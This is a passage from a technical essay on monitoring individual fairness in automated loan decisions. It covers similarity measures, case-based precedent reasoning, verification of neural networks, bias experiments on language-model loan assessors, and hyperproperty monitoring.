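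But premiums change too, for instance when house prices fall and loans become riskier. A lender could use only precedents from the last 90 days. This creates another chain, this time over time, because rates could move by 0.25 points every 90 days and by a full point in about a year. The lender may want a slow drift like this, since fairness over time only rules out drastic changes without warning.

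### Comparing real applicants with invented ones

Read literally, the Lipschitz condition also covers applicants who don't exist, because it applies to every input the system could receive. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) argue in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* that this makes the condition unsuitable for monitoring.

Their method grew out of the scandal over diesel cars whose software cleaned the exhaust properly only under official test conditions. For these cars, they use a threshold rule. If a car's speed stays within 15 km/h of the official test throughout a drive, its emissions must stay within a set distance of its emissions in the test. For one 2020 Audi, they estimated test emissions of 86 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and allowed a deviation of 88 mg. A computer search found a driving pattern within the 15 km/h margin with predicted emissions of 182 mg,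 8 mg over the limit, though nobody had yet driven that pattern in the real car. The distances are easy to define in this case because speed and emissions have undisputed units.

Biewer and colleagues make three objections to the Lipschitz condition for systems that assess people. One is that a limit strictly proportional to distance is too crude. They illustrate this with a made-up hiring system that scores applicants from 0 to 1. Two applicants whose skill marks differ slightly get 0.53 and 0.50, which Biewer and colleagues consider fair. The distance between the applicants is only about 0.0045, so L must be at least 6.7 to allow the 0.03 gap in their scores. In a modified system, two applicants at a distance of 0.0313 get 0.67 and 0.49. Biewer and colleagues consider this gap of 0.18 unfair, but with L at 6.7 the condition allows a gap of up to 0.21.

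They also object that many possible inputs describe no plausible person, so treating them unfairly harms nobody. Finally, a monitor would have to compare each applicant with potentially every other input, of which there may be an enormous number.

Their alternative, func-fairness, replaces L × d(x, y) with a limit that can be any function of distance. In the hiring example, they choose a function that is steep for very similar applicants and flatter for less similar ones. It allows about 0.037 for the small gap and about 0.126 for the large one, so only the large gap breaches the limit. One member of each pair must be an actual applicant, but the other can be invented.

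A monitor for this norm takes a real applicant and spends the available time searching for the invented applicant that comes closest to a breach or, if there are breaches, exceeds the limit by the most. For Carla, it might run the network on a copy of her application with an income $50 lower. Biewer and colleagues decided against comparing only real applicants, because unfair treatment would then be detected only if a suitable counterpart, such as Anna, happened to apply to the same bank.

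If the search finds a breach, the breach is real between the actual applicant and the invented one, but a person has to judge whether the invented applicant is plausible. The search can also miss breaches. Biewer and colleagues describe their application as a toy example that is not ready for real use.

The three objections concern separate choices. The hiring example is evidence against a limit strictly proportional to distance, but adding a constant is enough to handle it. With a constant of 0.03 and an L of 4, the limit would be about 0.048 for the small gap and 0.155 for the large one. Monitoring becomes easier because one member of each pair is fixed and an incomplete search is accepted, and a lender could do both while keeping the Lipschitz limit. The threshold rule fits the same scheme, with a limit of 0.25 points up to $100 and no limit beyond that. Whichever limit the lender chooses,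 the monitor must be able to run the network on invented applications, so a log of past decisions is not enough.

### Who chooses the measure of similarity

Real applicants differ in several ways at once, and someone has to combine these differences into one measure. Suppose Anna's and Carla's incomes differ by $60 and the loans they want by $3,000. If the limits are $100 for income and $5,000 for loan size, applied separately, the two applicants are comparable and the gap of 0.30 points between their rates is a breach. If the lender instead divides each difference by its limit, adds the results and allows a maximum of 1, Anna and Carla are not comparable, because their total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the same gap is no longer a breach.

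A lender that chooses its own measure of similarity can therefore choose one that stops its decisions from counting as breaches. It could add postcode to the measure, so that applicants from a rich district never count as similar to those from a poor one. The margin norm would then permit redlining, the practice of denying or limiting financial services in particular neighbourhoods.

Dwork and colleagues therefore think that the measure of who is similar should be public and open to revision. They expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Ideally it would capture the truth, but they accept that in practice it will be society's best approximation. They also say that justifying the availability of such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

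*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) endorses the aim of imposing the measure of similarity from outside, and mentions Ilvento's alternative of including a human arbiter. Dwork and colleagues discuss a similar idea, having a panel of experts judge how far apart selected pairs of people are. They suggest that machine learning could help within a single social group, but that comparisons between groups may need human insight. Because experts are expensive, Dwork and colleagues also ask how few pairs the panel could judge, and leave the question open. *The Fairness Field Guide* assigns the task of setting the measure to the people who set policy, and warns that it is not simple and that people who are similar in one context may not be in another.

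Dwork and colleagues give the credit score as an example of a similarity measure that lenders already have, but they note that a single score seems to measure quality rather than similarity. A retired borrower with a small pension and a young one with a large student debt could have the same score for quite different reasons.

A good measure may also need facts that the decision system never receives. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* predicts that in many realistic settings the right measure will not be a simple function of the recorded features. Dwork and colleagues point out that a monitor can still test a system using a measure based on data the system lacks, but somebody has to collect those data. Some methods also use a similarity measure to train the model, so a flaw in the measure could affect both the model and its monitor.

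The monitor may not need a similarity measure. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls the measure "notoriously hard to obtain" and proposes a test that doesn't use one. The test replaces the protected attributes in an applicant's file, such as sex and race, and their close proxies with the values of an advantaged group. It then runs the system again and checks whether the decision changes. This takes two runs per decision and doesn't involve other applicants.

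But the test can only show whether a protected attribute, such as an applicant's sex, changed a decision. It would miss a gap between Anna and Carla that had another cause. Someone must also decide which details are proxies and which are legitimate qualifications, and Barach acknowledges that the test misses proxies nobody has listed. Sorting them this way is much like choosing a similarity measure, since both determine which differences between people may affect the outcome.

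### Precedent as "at least as strong"

Lawyers have another way to relate a new case to an old one, which doesn't require measuring the distance between them. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, explains that legal questions often have no clear rules, only factors that count for or against a conclusion. Courts weigh these factors in individual cases, which then become precedents. In 2011 Horty proposed a formal model of how precedents constrain later decisions. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) developed the model further and tested it on data in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*.

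The model assigns a direction to each relevant fact. For a mortgage, a higher income favours approval and a larger loan favours refusal. If the lender approved someone with an income of $5,000 who asked to borrow $200,000, it must also approve an applicant with $5,500 who asks for $190,000, because she is at least as strong on every point. This is called a fortiori reasoning, meaning "with stronger reason". If she asks for $210,000 instead, she is stronger on one point and weaker on the other, so the precedent does not settle her case.

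A fortiori reasoning is stricter than the margin norm in one way and looser in another. The margin norm lets a lender charge a slightly stronger applicant up to 0.25 points more than a weaker one, whereas a fortiori reasoning forbids any extra charge. But a fortiori reasoning lets a lender approve an applicant with $5,000 and refuse one with $4,999, which the margin norm forbids. The lender can draw the line anywhere as long as it approves everyone above it, so the chain of 41 applicants is not a problem.

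The approach also works for graded outcomes. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with scores for the risk of reoffending. A 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence has a score of 5, and a 20-year-old man with four has a score of 8. A 25-year-old woman with two must then score between 5 and 8. Similarly, David's income lies between those of the two earlier borrowers, so he could get any rate from 6.00% to 6.60%, whereas the same two precedents left him without a permissible rate under the threshold rule.

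The model assumes that each fact points in the same direction whatever the other facts are. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom and colleagues show what happens when this assumption fails. They used an invented welfare benefit for people who visit a spouse in hospital. Living near the hospital helps a claim if the spouse is an in-patient and hurts it if the spouse is an out-patient. In a collection of 99,988 cases, 48.5% or 71.1% were consistent with all the others, depending on the statistical method used to choose the directions. After they removed the facts without a fixed direction and adjusted the rule to match, the figure rose to 100%.

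Real data can be much less consistent. The same paper includes an analysis of records of 5,873 people in Florida, published by the news outlet ProPublica, that show who reoffended within two years. Only 473 of these cases, or 8%, were consistent with all the others. A few unusual cases caused most of the conflicts. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. By a fortiori reasoning, his case implied that 4,036 people whose records gave less reason to expect reoffending would not reoffend either, but 1,765 of them did.

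A single conflict makes a case inconsistent, so the 8% is not the rate of breaches among pairs of cases. Reoffending is also a person's behaviour, not a decision about them, and van Woerkom and colleagues see no reason why it should follow precedent. When they kept only age and number of earlier offences, and replaced the real outcomes with the results of a simple risk rule, the data became fully consistent. A lender's past decisions might fall anywhere between these two findings, especially if many underwriters made them.

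Van Woerkom and colleagues then examined COMPAS, a real program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Across 11,671 records, its risk scores were between 0% and 14% consistent, depending on the type of score and the method. This surprised them, because the developers had indicated that the scores came largely from weighted sums, which should follow a fortiori reasoning. They concluded that the most likely cause was missing data, since the program also uses information, for instance about drug problems, that ProPublica did not have. A person whose score seems too low may have an advantage that is not in the records. Likewise, a monitor without all the facts behind a mortgage decision may report breaches that never happened.

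By contrast, 84% of the program's recommendations on how closely to supervise each defendant were consistent. For these, van Woerkom and colleagues had the main inputs, the risk scores. When they used scores converted to a scale from 1 to 10, the figure rose to 100%. A correct conversion would preserve the order of the scores and could not raise consistency, so they looked for a mistake in the data. They found, for example, that one person with a raw score of 0.14 had a converted score of 7, while another with a raw score of 0.11 had an 8.

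## How a learned model comes to follow the norm

After choosing a measure of similarity and a margin, the lender still needs a model that keeps to them. According to the 2019 claim, this is the easy part, because a network trained on past decisions will tend to repeat those decisions. Whether it is easy depends on what training does and how strict the norm is.

### What ordinary training achieves

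A network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out nearly random. The training program feeds the network a batch of old applications and, for each one, treats the difference between the network's interest rate and the lender's actual rate as an error. It averages these errors and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this with new batches, often many thousands of times.

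Similar applicants tend to get similar rates as a by-product, because their details are nearly the same numbers and the network turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs unless its weights are large. But no step in the procedure compares one applicant with another, so nothing in it works directly to close the gap between Anna's rate and Carla's.

A low average error can also hide large individual errors. Suppose a network sets 100,000 rates, matches the lender's staff exactly in 99,900 cases and is one percentage point too high in the other 100. The average error is only 0.001 points, the same as if the network had overcharged just 10 borrowers by 10 points each. With an average that low, at most 1% of the rates can be wrong by 0.1 points or more, but there is no useful limit on the largest error.

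The margin norm depends on the largest error. If the staff never charged comparable applicants rates more than 0.15 points apart, and the network's rates never differed from the staff's by more than 0.05 points, then comparable applicants' rates could differ by at most 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.25 points. Ordinary training guarantees neither condition. The average error is also measured on applications the lender already has, and next year's applicants may differ from them.

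A high rate of compliance therefore isn't enough. If a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and 99.9% are within the margin of all comparable decisions, 100 decisions still breach the norm. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) gives a real example from a dataset of medical claims. One training method kept 99.1% of predictions the same when only the patient's gender changed, but the predictions for the other 393 people changed.

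Zhang and Sun also trained networks on public datasets without any special method, then changed one sensitive attribute in each test record. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, changing only age altered 11.5% of the decisions, and changing only gender altered 13%. On a dataset about law students, changing gender altered more than 74% of the predictions about who would pass the bar exam. Most measures of similarity would count two people who differ only in gender as comparable, so these networks often failed in the easiest cases.

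### Equally accurate models can disagree

A lender that trains a network twice on the same files will usually get two different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. The two networks may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual applicants, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) lists credit scoring among the fields where this happens. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes that some patients' results from medical models depend on a random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

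The disagreement can be widespread. In a study of college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), two models placed 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, although neither model was more lenient overall. That figure includes shifts to a neighbouring tenth, and it doesn't show that the models were equally accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) is more reassuring, arguing that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that disagreement may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests.

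The margin norm compares two applicants, not two models, so multiplicity does not itself breach it. Two networks could both keep to the margin and still give Carla different rates. But multiplicity makes her rate depend partly on chance, even when the model is highly accurate. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a way to find applicants in her position. A program makes slightly altered copies of an application and counts how often other good models' predictions for the copies conflict with the chosen model's prediction for the original.

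Developers can also reduce the disagreement between models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines a procedure by Roth and Tolbert that updates two models until they approximately agree on almost all cases, without making either less accurate. The models may still disagree on the remaining cases, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that developers with limited data cannot observe every point where models disagree.

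### Training with the norm in mind

The simplest improvement is to penalise the network for treating similar inputs differently. The training program takes pairs of comparable applicants, measures the gap between the network's outputs for them and adds a penalty for it to the average error. The developer chooses the measure of similarity and the weight of the penalty. This usually narrows the gaps, but it doesn't guarantee similar treatment, even for the pairs used in training, because the program may stop while some penalty remains. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in the first stage of their method and add a second stage to address it.

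Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and multiplying these factors gives a limit for the whole network. If each layer in a three-layer network can at most double a distance, the whole network can increase it at most eightfold. A designer can cap the factors, for instance by scaling down the weights after each training step.

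This guarantees Dwork's Lipschitz condition for every pair of possible applicants, including invented ones. The guarantee uses the distance the designer built into the cap. That distance is usually a simple formula, so it cannot easily include an expert's judgement of which applicants are comparable. The network also can no longer reproduce any steep step in the lender's old policy, even a justified one.

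A cap cannot do the same for yes-or-no decisions. Even if a score rises smoothly, a lender that approves everyone above 0.5 will change its decision between 0.499 and 0.501. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) mentions such boundaries as a reason worst-case guarantees are difficult for classifiers. The chain of 41 applicants had the same problem. If a norm covers every possible applicant, the chain has no gap where the answer could change.

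Certified training works with whole neighbourhoods of inputs instead of sampled pairs. For each training example, the program calculates a range that must contain the network's outputs for all similar inputs, then adjusts the weights to shrink that range. Ma and colleagues use this idea to repair a trained network. They first shrink the ranges inside the network, then solve a system of constraints to find new weights for the last layer. If the solver succeeds, everyone in the neighbourhood of each repaired case gets the same classification. Members of a neighbourhood may differ in protected attributes and, in one version, slightly in other details.

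The guarantee does not cover new applicants outside those neighbourhoods. On four datasets, the repair improved fairness by an average of about 96% across the full data and 93% across the whole input space, compared with roughly 71% and 73% for the best earlier methods.

Zhang and Sun aim for a model that follows the norm on every input. They start with a network that ignores the sensitive attribute and prove this with a verification program, which took 2 to 38 minutes for their six datasets. During training, they randomly replace the attribute in the examples, with probabilities chosen so that its influence on the weights cancels out on average. In their tests, changing the attribute never changed a decision, and average accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than with ordinary training. Training took about 2% longer.

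They present this as a guarantee for the finished network, but their central theorem describes the weights "in expectation", which is weaker than a proof about one particular network. Their definition of similarity is also narrow, since two people must match in everything except the sensitive attribute. A lender could get the same guarantee by deleting that attribute from each application before the network receives it. Neither method limits the difference between Anna's and Carla's rates if their incomes differ by $20.

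### Proving that a finished model complies

Static verification tries to prove that a finished network meets the norm for every input in a stated range. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a property with the same form as the threshold rule, in which the limit ε applies to each input separately. The verifier works with two copies of the network, one for each applicant, and calculates an upper bound on the difference between their outputs. If that bound is no greater than the margin δ, the network complies.

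*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains the main trade-off between exact and approximate verification methods. Exact methods translate the whole network into a mathematical problem and can in principle always determine whether it follows the norm, but they do not scale to large networks. Approximate methods calculate a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. They are much faster, but the ranges can be too wide and cause false alarms.

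A tiny network from Ma and colleagues shows why. One input, a, lies between 0 and 8, and another, b, between −1 and 1. One unit computes a + 6b and another a − 6b. Each can reach 14, so an approximate method allows for a total of 28. But the first reaches 14 only when b is 1, and the second only when b is −1. Their actual total is 2a, which is at most 16.

Branch and bound reduces such errors by splitting the problem into smaller cases and recalculating the ranges for each. Fukuda and colleagues split according to which of the two applicants produces the larger value at a chosen unit. They tested networks with 305 to 9,518 units. For the smallest networks, from a benchmark on avoiding aircraft collisions, an earlier approximate method solved 42 of 230 problems, and splitting solved another 67, each within seven minutes. For the largest network, which classifies handwritten digits, the two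 methods together solved 50 of 156.

These results go beyond the limit of about 1,000 neurons that Gupta and colleagues described in 2025 as usual for verification. They also improve on an earlier fairness result. Zhang and Sun report that Fairify, a 2023 verifier, proved none of 25 trained classifiers fair, finding violations in 19 and leaving 6 undecided. But Fukuda and colleagues checked the image networks only in small regions around individual images. For a lender, this would be like proving that rates vary little among applicants who closely resemble one customer.

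*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens as the definition of similarity widens. It used two very small networks that predict income from census data, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 50. For each person, the tool tried to prove that the prediction would stay the same if the sensitive attribute changed and the other attributes moved by up to a set amount.

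| Permitted change in other attributes | Proved, 16 + 8 neurons | Time per person | Proved, 50 neurons | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.8 seconds | 87% | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.4 seconds | 82% | 10 seconds |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.2 seconds | 71% | 22 seconds |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.5 seconds | 27% | 99 seconds |

A lender that wants a broad definition of "comparable" will therefore get fewer proofs and wait longer for them. Even when all the proofs succeed, they cover only the people tested and people with similar data. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) stresses that individual fairness concerns every possible pair of people, so proofs around particular inputs cannot establish it. The paper combines a verifier with a random search for the worst violations. In one network trained on census data, people who differed only in protected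 attributes got scores that fell into as many as 19 distinct groups. On average, only about 4 of the 2,245 violations found were this severe, few enough for an ordinary test to miss.

NNV3 also has a statistical mode for larger networks. It tests a sample of inputs and calculates a set that should contain the output for a new input with at least 99.9% probability, if the new input comes from the same population. Tumlin and colleagues tried this on a program that detects objects in images. For a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a 99.9% guarantee would still allow about 100 exceptions.

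The 2019 claim is right that the loose norm it describes is easy to build in, since an ordinary network can follow past decisions closely on average with little effort. The stricter norm that the monitor must check, which sets a margin and allows no exceptions, is hard to build in as well as to monitor. A cap on the rate of change can build in this norm for interest rates, but the lender has to accept how the cap measures similarity and how it affects policy.

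### Language models as loan assessors

A lender could also use a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text, to judge applications. NNV3 cannot yet verify the attention mechanism that most of these models use, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, made two versions of each of 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The applicant's finances were the same in both, but one version described a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Four small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, then approved or refused each version.

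Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, 20.6 percentage points in New York, where it refused about 55% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 34% of the others. Its average gap across states and groups was 12 points, while Mistral-7B's was 0.6. Instructions to avoid bias had mixed effects. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

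The gaps may understate how often the two versions got different answers. If a model refuses one applicant only in the minority neighbourhood and another only in the white one, the two cases cancel out in the refusal rates. At least 20.6% of the New York pairs must have got different answers, and Mistral could still have answered many pairs differently despite its small gap. On the other hand, the applications contained no credit scores, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They did not test larger models, which lenders are more likely to use.

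Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found no such gap when they changed applicants' names instead. They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income and loan details, but one used a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. Approval rates were about equal. Their main model, Gemma-3-12B, was somewhat larger than those in the neighbourhood study, and the applications included credit scores, so several differences could explain the contrast. The two applications in some pairs may also have received different decisions, even though the overall rates were about equal.

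In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured group gaps and individual differences separately. He had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, education levels and social classes, while keeping the facts the same. Those two models and a third system, Jev, then decided what remedy each complaint deserved.

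A system can treat groups almost equally and still treat like cases differently. On 1,000 complaints kept aside for the final test, the rates at which groups were awarded money differed by at most 0.5 percentage points, yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had altered the facts, but the differences persisted among those in which two independent checking models found no important change. Putting every complaint into one standard style greatly reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social class, but did not make individual decisions more stable.

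Another way to build the norm into a language model is to show it similar past cases along with each new one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on refund, warranty and claim requests that were close calls under written rules. Each request came with three near-copies, and the experimenters changed either the copies' recorded decisions or their facts.

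DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39.1 percentage points when the recorded decisions changed from "deny" to "approve". Three of the six Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded decisions. The largest ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not detectably do so. This is not necessarily a fault, because the models were supposed to decide by the written rules, and a recorded decision could be wrong. But it means that showing a model precedents does not reliably make it follow them.

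The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases came without recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models had approval rates 13 to 41 points lower if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. One DeepSeek example suggests a reason. A guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The complaint looked minor beside cases with no hot water or no running water at all, and DeepSeek refused it six times out of six. It approved the same request every time when the past complaints were weaker. If a lender's model behaved this way, an applicant's result could depend on which old files the search happened to retrieve.

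### Whether a proof makes monitoring unnecessary

Gupta and colleagues prove that if a model satisfies the norm for all inputs, so does every sequence of decisions it makes. If a lender could prove that its network keeps to the margin for every possible pair of applicants, it would therefore avoid these failures, and a monitor would have nothing to find. This argument is valid, but it relies on three premises that a lender may not be able to guarantee.

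One premise of the proof is that the customer receives the network's output unchanged. But managers may override that output, and even a harmless-looking rule applied to it can invalidate the proof. Suppose the network gives two comparable applicants rates of 6.14% and 6.36%, which are 0.22 points apart. If the lender rounds to the nearest tenth, the rates become 6.1% and 6.4%, and the 0.30-point difference is a breach. Other rules may be meant to improve fairness. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add rules that block or change a network's predictions where discrimination is likely, and report 40% to 70% fewer discriminatory decisions. A verifier could include fixed rules like these in its proof, but not a manager's judgement.

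The objection also assumes that all the decisions come from the same version of the network. Suppose one version gives Anna a rate of 6.10% and a retrained version later gives Carla 6.50%. Each version may keep to the margin for every pair of applicants it assesses, yet Anna's and Carla's rates are 0.40 points apart. A separate proof for each version does not prevent this, so the lender would need a proof that relates the two versions or a monitor that compares their decisions.

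Finally, the proof must use the right measure of similarity. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) criticises tests that change only a protected attribute, because other details, such as postcode, may be closely related to race. It proposes comparing people from different groups whose finances match. In the neighbourhood experiment, the applications never stated the applicant's race, so a proof that changing a "race" field had no effect would be trivial and would miss the gap of 20.6 points.

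A monitor that used the same poor measure would miss it too, so this last point supports monitoring only if the monitor has a better measure or more facts. A proof can still make the monitor's work easier. When a single version made the decisions, the monitor can check in each file whether the application was within the proof's range, whether that version produced the rate, and whether the customer received the rate unchanged. If any check fails, or if two versions were in use, the monitor has to compare the applicants' decisions directly.

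## Comparing decisions in pairs

Comparing applicants' decisions is harder than checking files one at a time. The margin norm concerns pairs of decisions, so no single decision can show a breach, and a monitor has to keep old decisions and compare each new one with them. The monitor can prove a breach by finding one bad pair, but it cannot prove from a record without bad pairs that none can ever occur. It can find a breach only if comparable applicants have applied to this lender. For a mortgage lender, this limitation matters far more than the effort of making the comparisons.

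### Requirements on more than one run

Computer scientists call one execution of a program a run, and the record of what happened in it a trace. For a lender, a run might be one application, from submission to offer. The 30%-of-income rule applies to single runs, since each file passes or fails by itself. A rule like this is a property, defined as the set of traces it allows. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement that allows or forbids whole collections of traces. A hyperproperty is therefore a set of sets of traces. The margin norm forbids any collection that contains both Anna's offer of 6.10% and Carla's of 6.40%, although it allows either offer on its own.

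*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour, 2021) describes a real breach of this kind on EDAS, a website that manages submissions to academic conferences. An author could see a table with the status of each of his papers and its session at the conference. Two papers were "pending", so he was not supposed to know their outcome. But the session column read "not yet assigned" for one and was blank for the other. It also read "not yet assigned" for a paper that another conference had already accepted, and was blank for a rejected one. He could therefore work out which pending paper the conference had accepted, but only by comparing rows.

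The margin norm is a k-safety hyperproperty, which means that every breach shows up in at most k runs and nothing that happens later can undo it. Chalupa and Henzinger (2023), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties With Prefix Transducers*, explain that a monitor can check such norms by examining runs k at a time. For the margin norm, k is 2. For a norm requiring that any three comparable borrowers include two with the same rate, k is 3. A promise to answer customers within a day on average is not k-safety for any k, because quick answers later can make up for slow ones now.

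One could also treat the lender's whole history as a single long run, as Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) do for the monitor described below. The margin norm then becomes an ordinary property of that run, but this saves no work because the monitor still has to compare the decisions within the run.

### One bad pair is enough

Anna's and Carla's offers show that the lender has broken the norm. But while the lender keeps making decisions, no record can show that it will always comply. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) proves this for every norm about all pairs of runs, except trivial norms that nothing could break.

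Their proof starts with any finite record that contains no breach. Since the norm is not trivial, some pair of runs would break it. Adding that pair to the record creates a longer record that contains a breach, so the original record cannot have guaranteed compliance. For the lender, the added pair could be two new applicants with identical details but rates of 6% and 7%.

The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about the system, so any pair of runs might come next. A monitor that also has a valid proof about the network can rule some pairs out. The impossibility proof also assumes that the record can keep growing. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that if the number of runs has a fixed limit, a monitor can reach a final verdict after observing them all. A monitor with complete records of every loan from 2025 can therefore establish that the lender committed no breach in those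 loans.

This asymmetry also applies to norms about single decisions. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023) point out in *If At First You Don't Succeed* that a monitor can detect violations of a requirement that something always holds, but can never confirm that it does. The same is true of the 30%-of-income rule, since no record proves that the lender will never refuse an affordable loan. Because both norms share this limit, it cannot explain why the margin norm is harder to monitor. The extra difficulty must come from what the monitor has to store and search, and from its need for comparable applicants.

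Evidence from two runs also has the weakness that the system may have differed between them. Achilleos and colleagues give the example of a server that must not allocate more memory if it is able to answer a query. If the server answers a query in one run but allocates memory after receiving a query in another, this does not prove a violation, because its internal state may have been different each time. Anna's and Carla's offers do prove that the lender broke the norm, but if the lender retrained its network between the two offers, they do not prove that either version would break it alone.

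### Observed and constructed runs

Some norms about several runs are even harder to monitor. Suppose a lender promises that every borrower with a high rate has at least one comparable borrower who pays the same rate. A monitor that only observes decisions can never determine whether the lender keeps this promise. If Carla has no such counterpart today, one may apply tomorrow, and even if every high-rate borrower has a counterpart today, the next one may not.

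*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) tested monitoring on 30 small programs, using a security requirement that for any two runs, a third with certain features must exist. A monitor that had only 200 observed runs of each program reported violations in several programs that met the requirement, because the necessary third run was possible but was not among the 200.

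Their remedy is to let the monitor build some runs itself, using a function called a generator. They call these runs constructed, as opposed to observed. What the monitor can conclude about the margin norm then depends on what the generator produces:

- If the generator produces only runs that the system could really produce, any breach the monitor finds is one the system would commit. A clean result may still miss breaches.
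- If the generator produces every run the system could produce, and perhaps some it could not, a clean result covers the whole system. A breach may be a false alarm.

For a lender, the simplest generator runs the network on an invented application. The output comes from the network itself, so a breach would show how it really behaves, but a few invented applications do not cover all possible ones. For a monitor without a generator, Chalupa and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Finkbeiner and colleagues, that it can refute a norm about all pairs but cannot confirm it.

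### No breach so far, or no breach possible

A clean record can therefore mean that the lender committed no breach among the decisions it made, but not that a breach is impossible. To prove this, Gupta and colleagues take a model with a clean record and change only how it treats two similar people who never applied, so that it treats the two very differently. The record stays the same, but the changed model does not comply.

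The 2019 claim about whether a lender's decisions ever differ too much from those in similar cases is ambiguous. If "ever" covers only the decisions in the lender's files, a monitor with complete records can check them all. If it includes all future decisions, observation alone can never show that the lender complies, so "not easy" understates the difficulty.

A regulator checking whether a lender has treated its customers properly needs an answer about the decisions the lender made, because those decisions affected people and the lender may have to correct them. Requiring proof that no breach is possible would go further than this purpose needs. It would count against the lender if the network treated two people differently, even if neither would ever apply. For yes-or-no decisions, the requirement would also rule out most sensible policies, as the chain of 41 applicants showed. Gupta and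 colleagues defend their focus on actual decisions similarly, saying it covers "only those inputs that matter".

A regulator deciding whether a lender may keep using its network has a different problem, because the people at risk have not applied yet. Even then, the regulator would usually need only a good estimate of how often future decisions will breach the norm, not proof that none ever could.

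A lender's clean record may depend too much on who happened to apply. Suppose two lenders use the same network. One has 200 customers and no breaches, while the other has 200,000 customers and several hundred breaches. It seems unfair to penalise only the larger lender, since both would have treated the same people in the same way. Biewer and colleagues had this worry when they decided to compare real applicants with invented ones.

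The objection is a good reason not to treat the two records as equal evidence, but it doesn't show that the regulator needs proof that no breach is possible. If the regulator also knows how many comparable pairs the monitor checked, it can see that the small lender's clean record is very weak evidence of compliance.

### What the monitor has to remember

A monitor for the 30%-of-income rule can check a file and then discard it. Bonakdarpour explains that monitors for single runs usually don't need to store the runs they have already checked. A monitor for a hyperproperty must keep a growing set of runs and check it again as new ones arrive.

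How much the monitor must store depends on the norm. Finkbeiner and colleagues compare two cases that are easy to translate into lending. If every borrower must get the same rate, the monitor only has to store the first rate and compare later ones with it. But if borrowers with the same details must get the same rate, the monitor has to store a rate for every set of details it has seen, because any of them might appear again.

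Monitoring norms about groups takes much less memory. Gupta and colleagues point out that a monitor for fairness between groups can discard individual decisions and keep a few statistics. To compare men's and women's approval rates, for example, it needs only the number of applications and approvals for each group. A monitor could not detect the breach between Anna and Carla from these four numbers.

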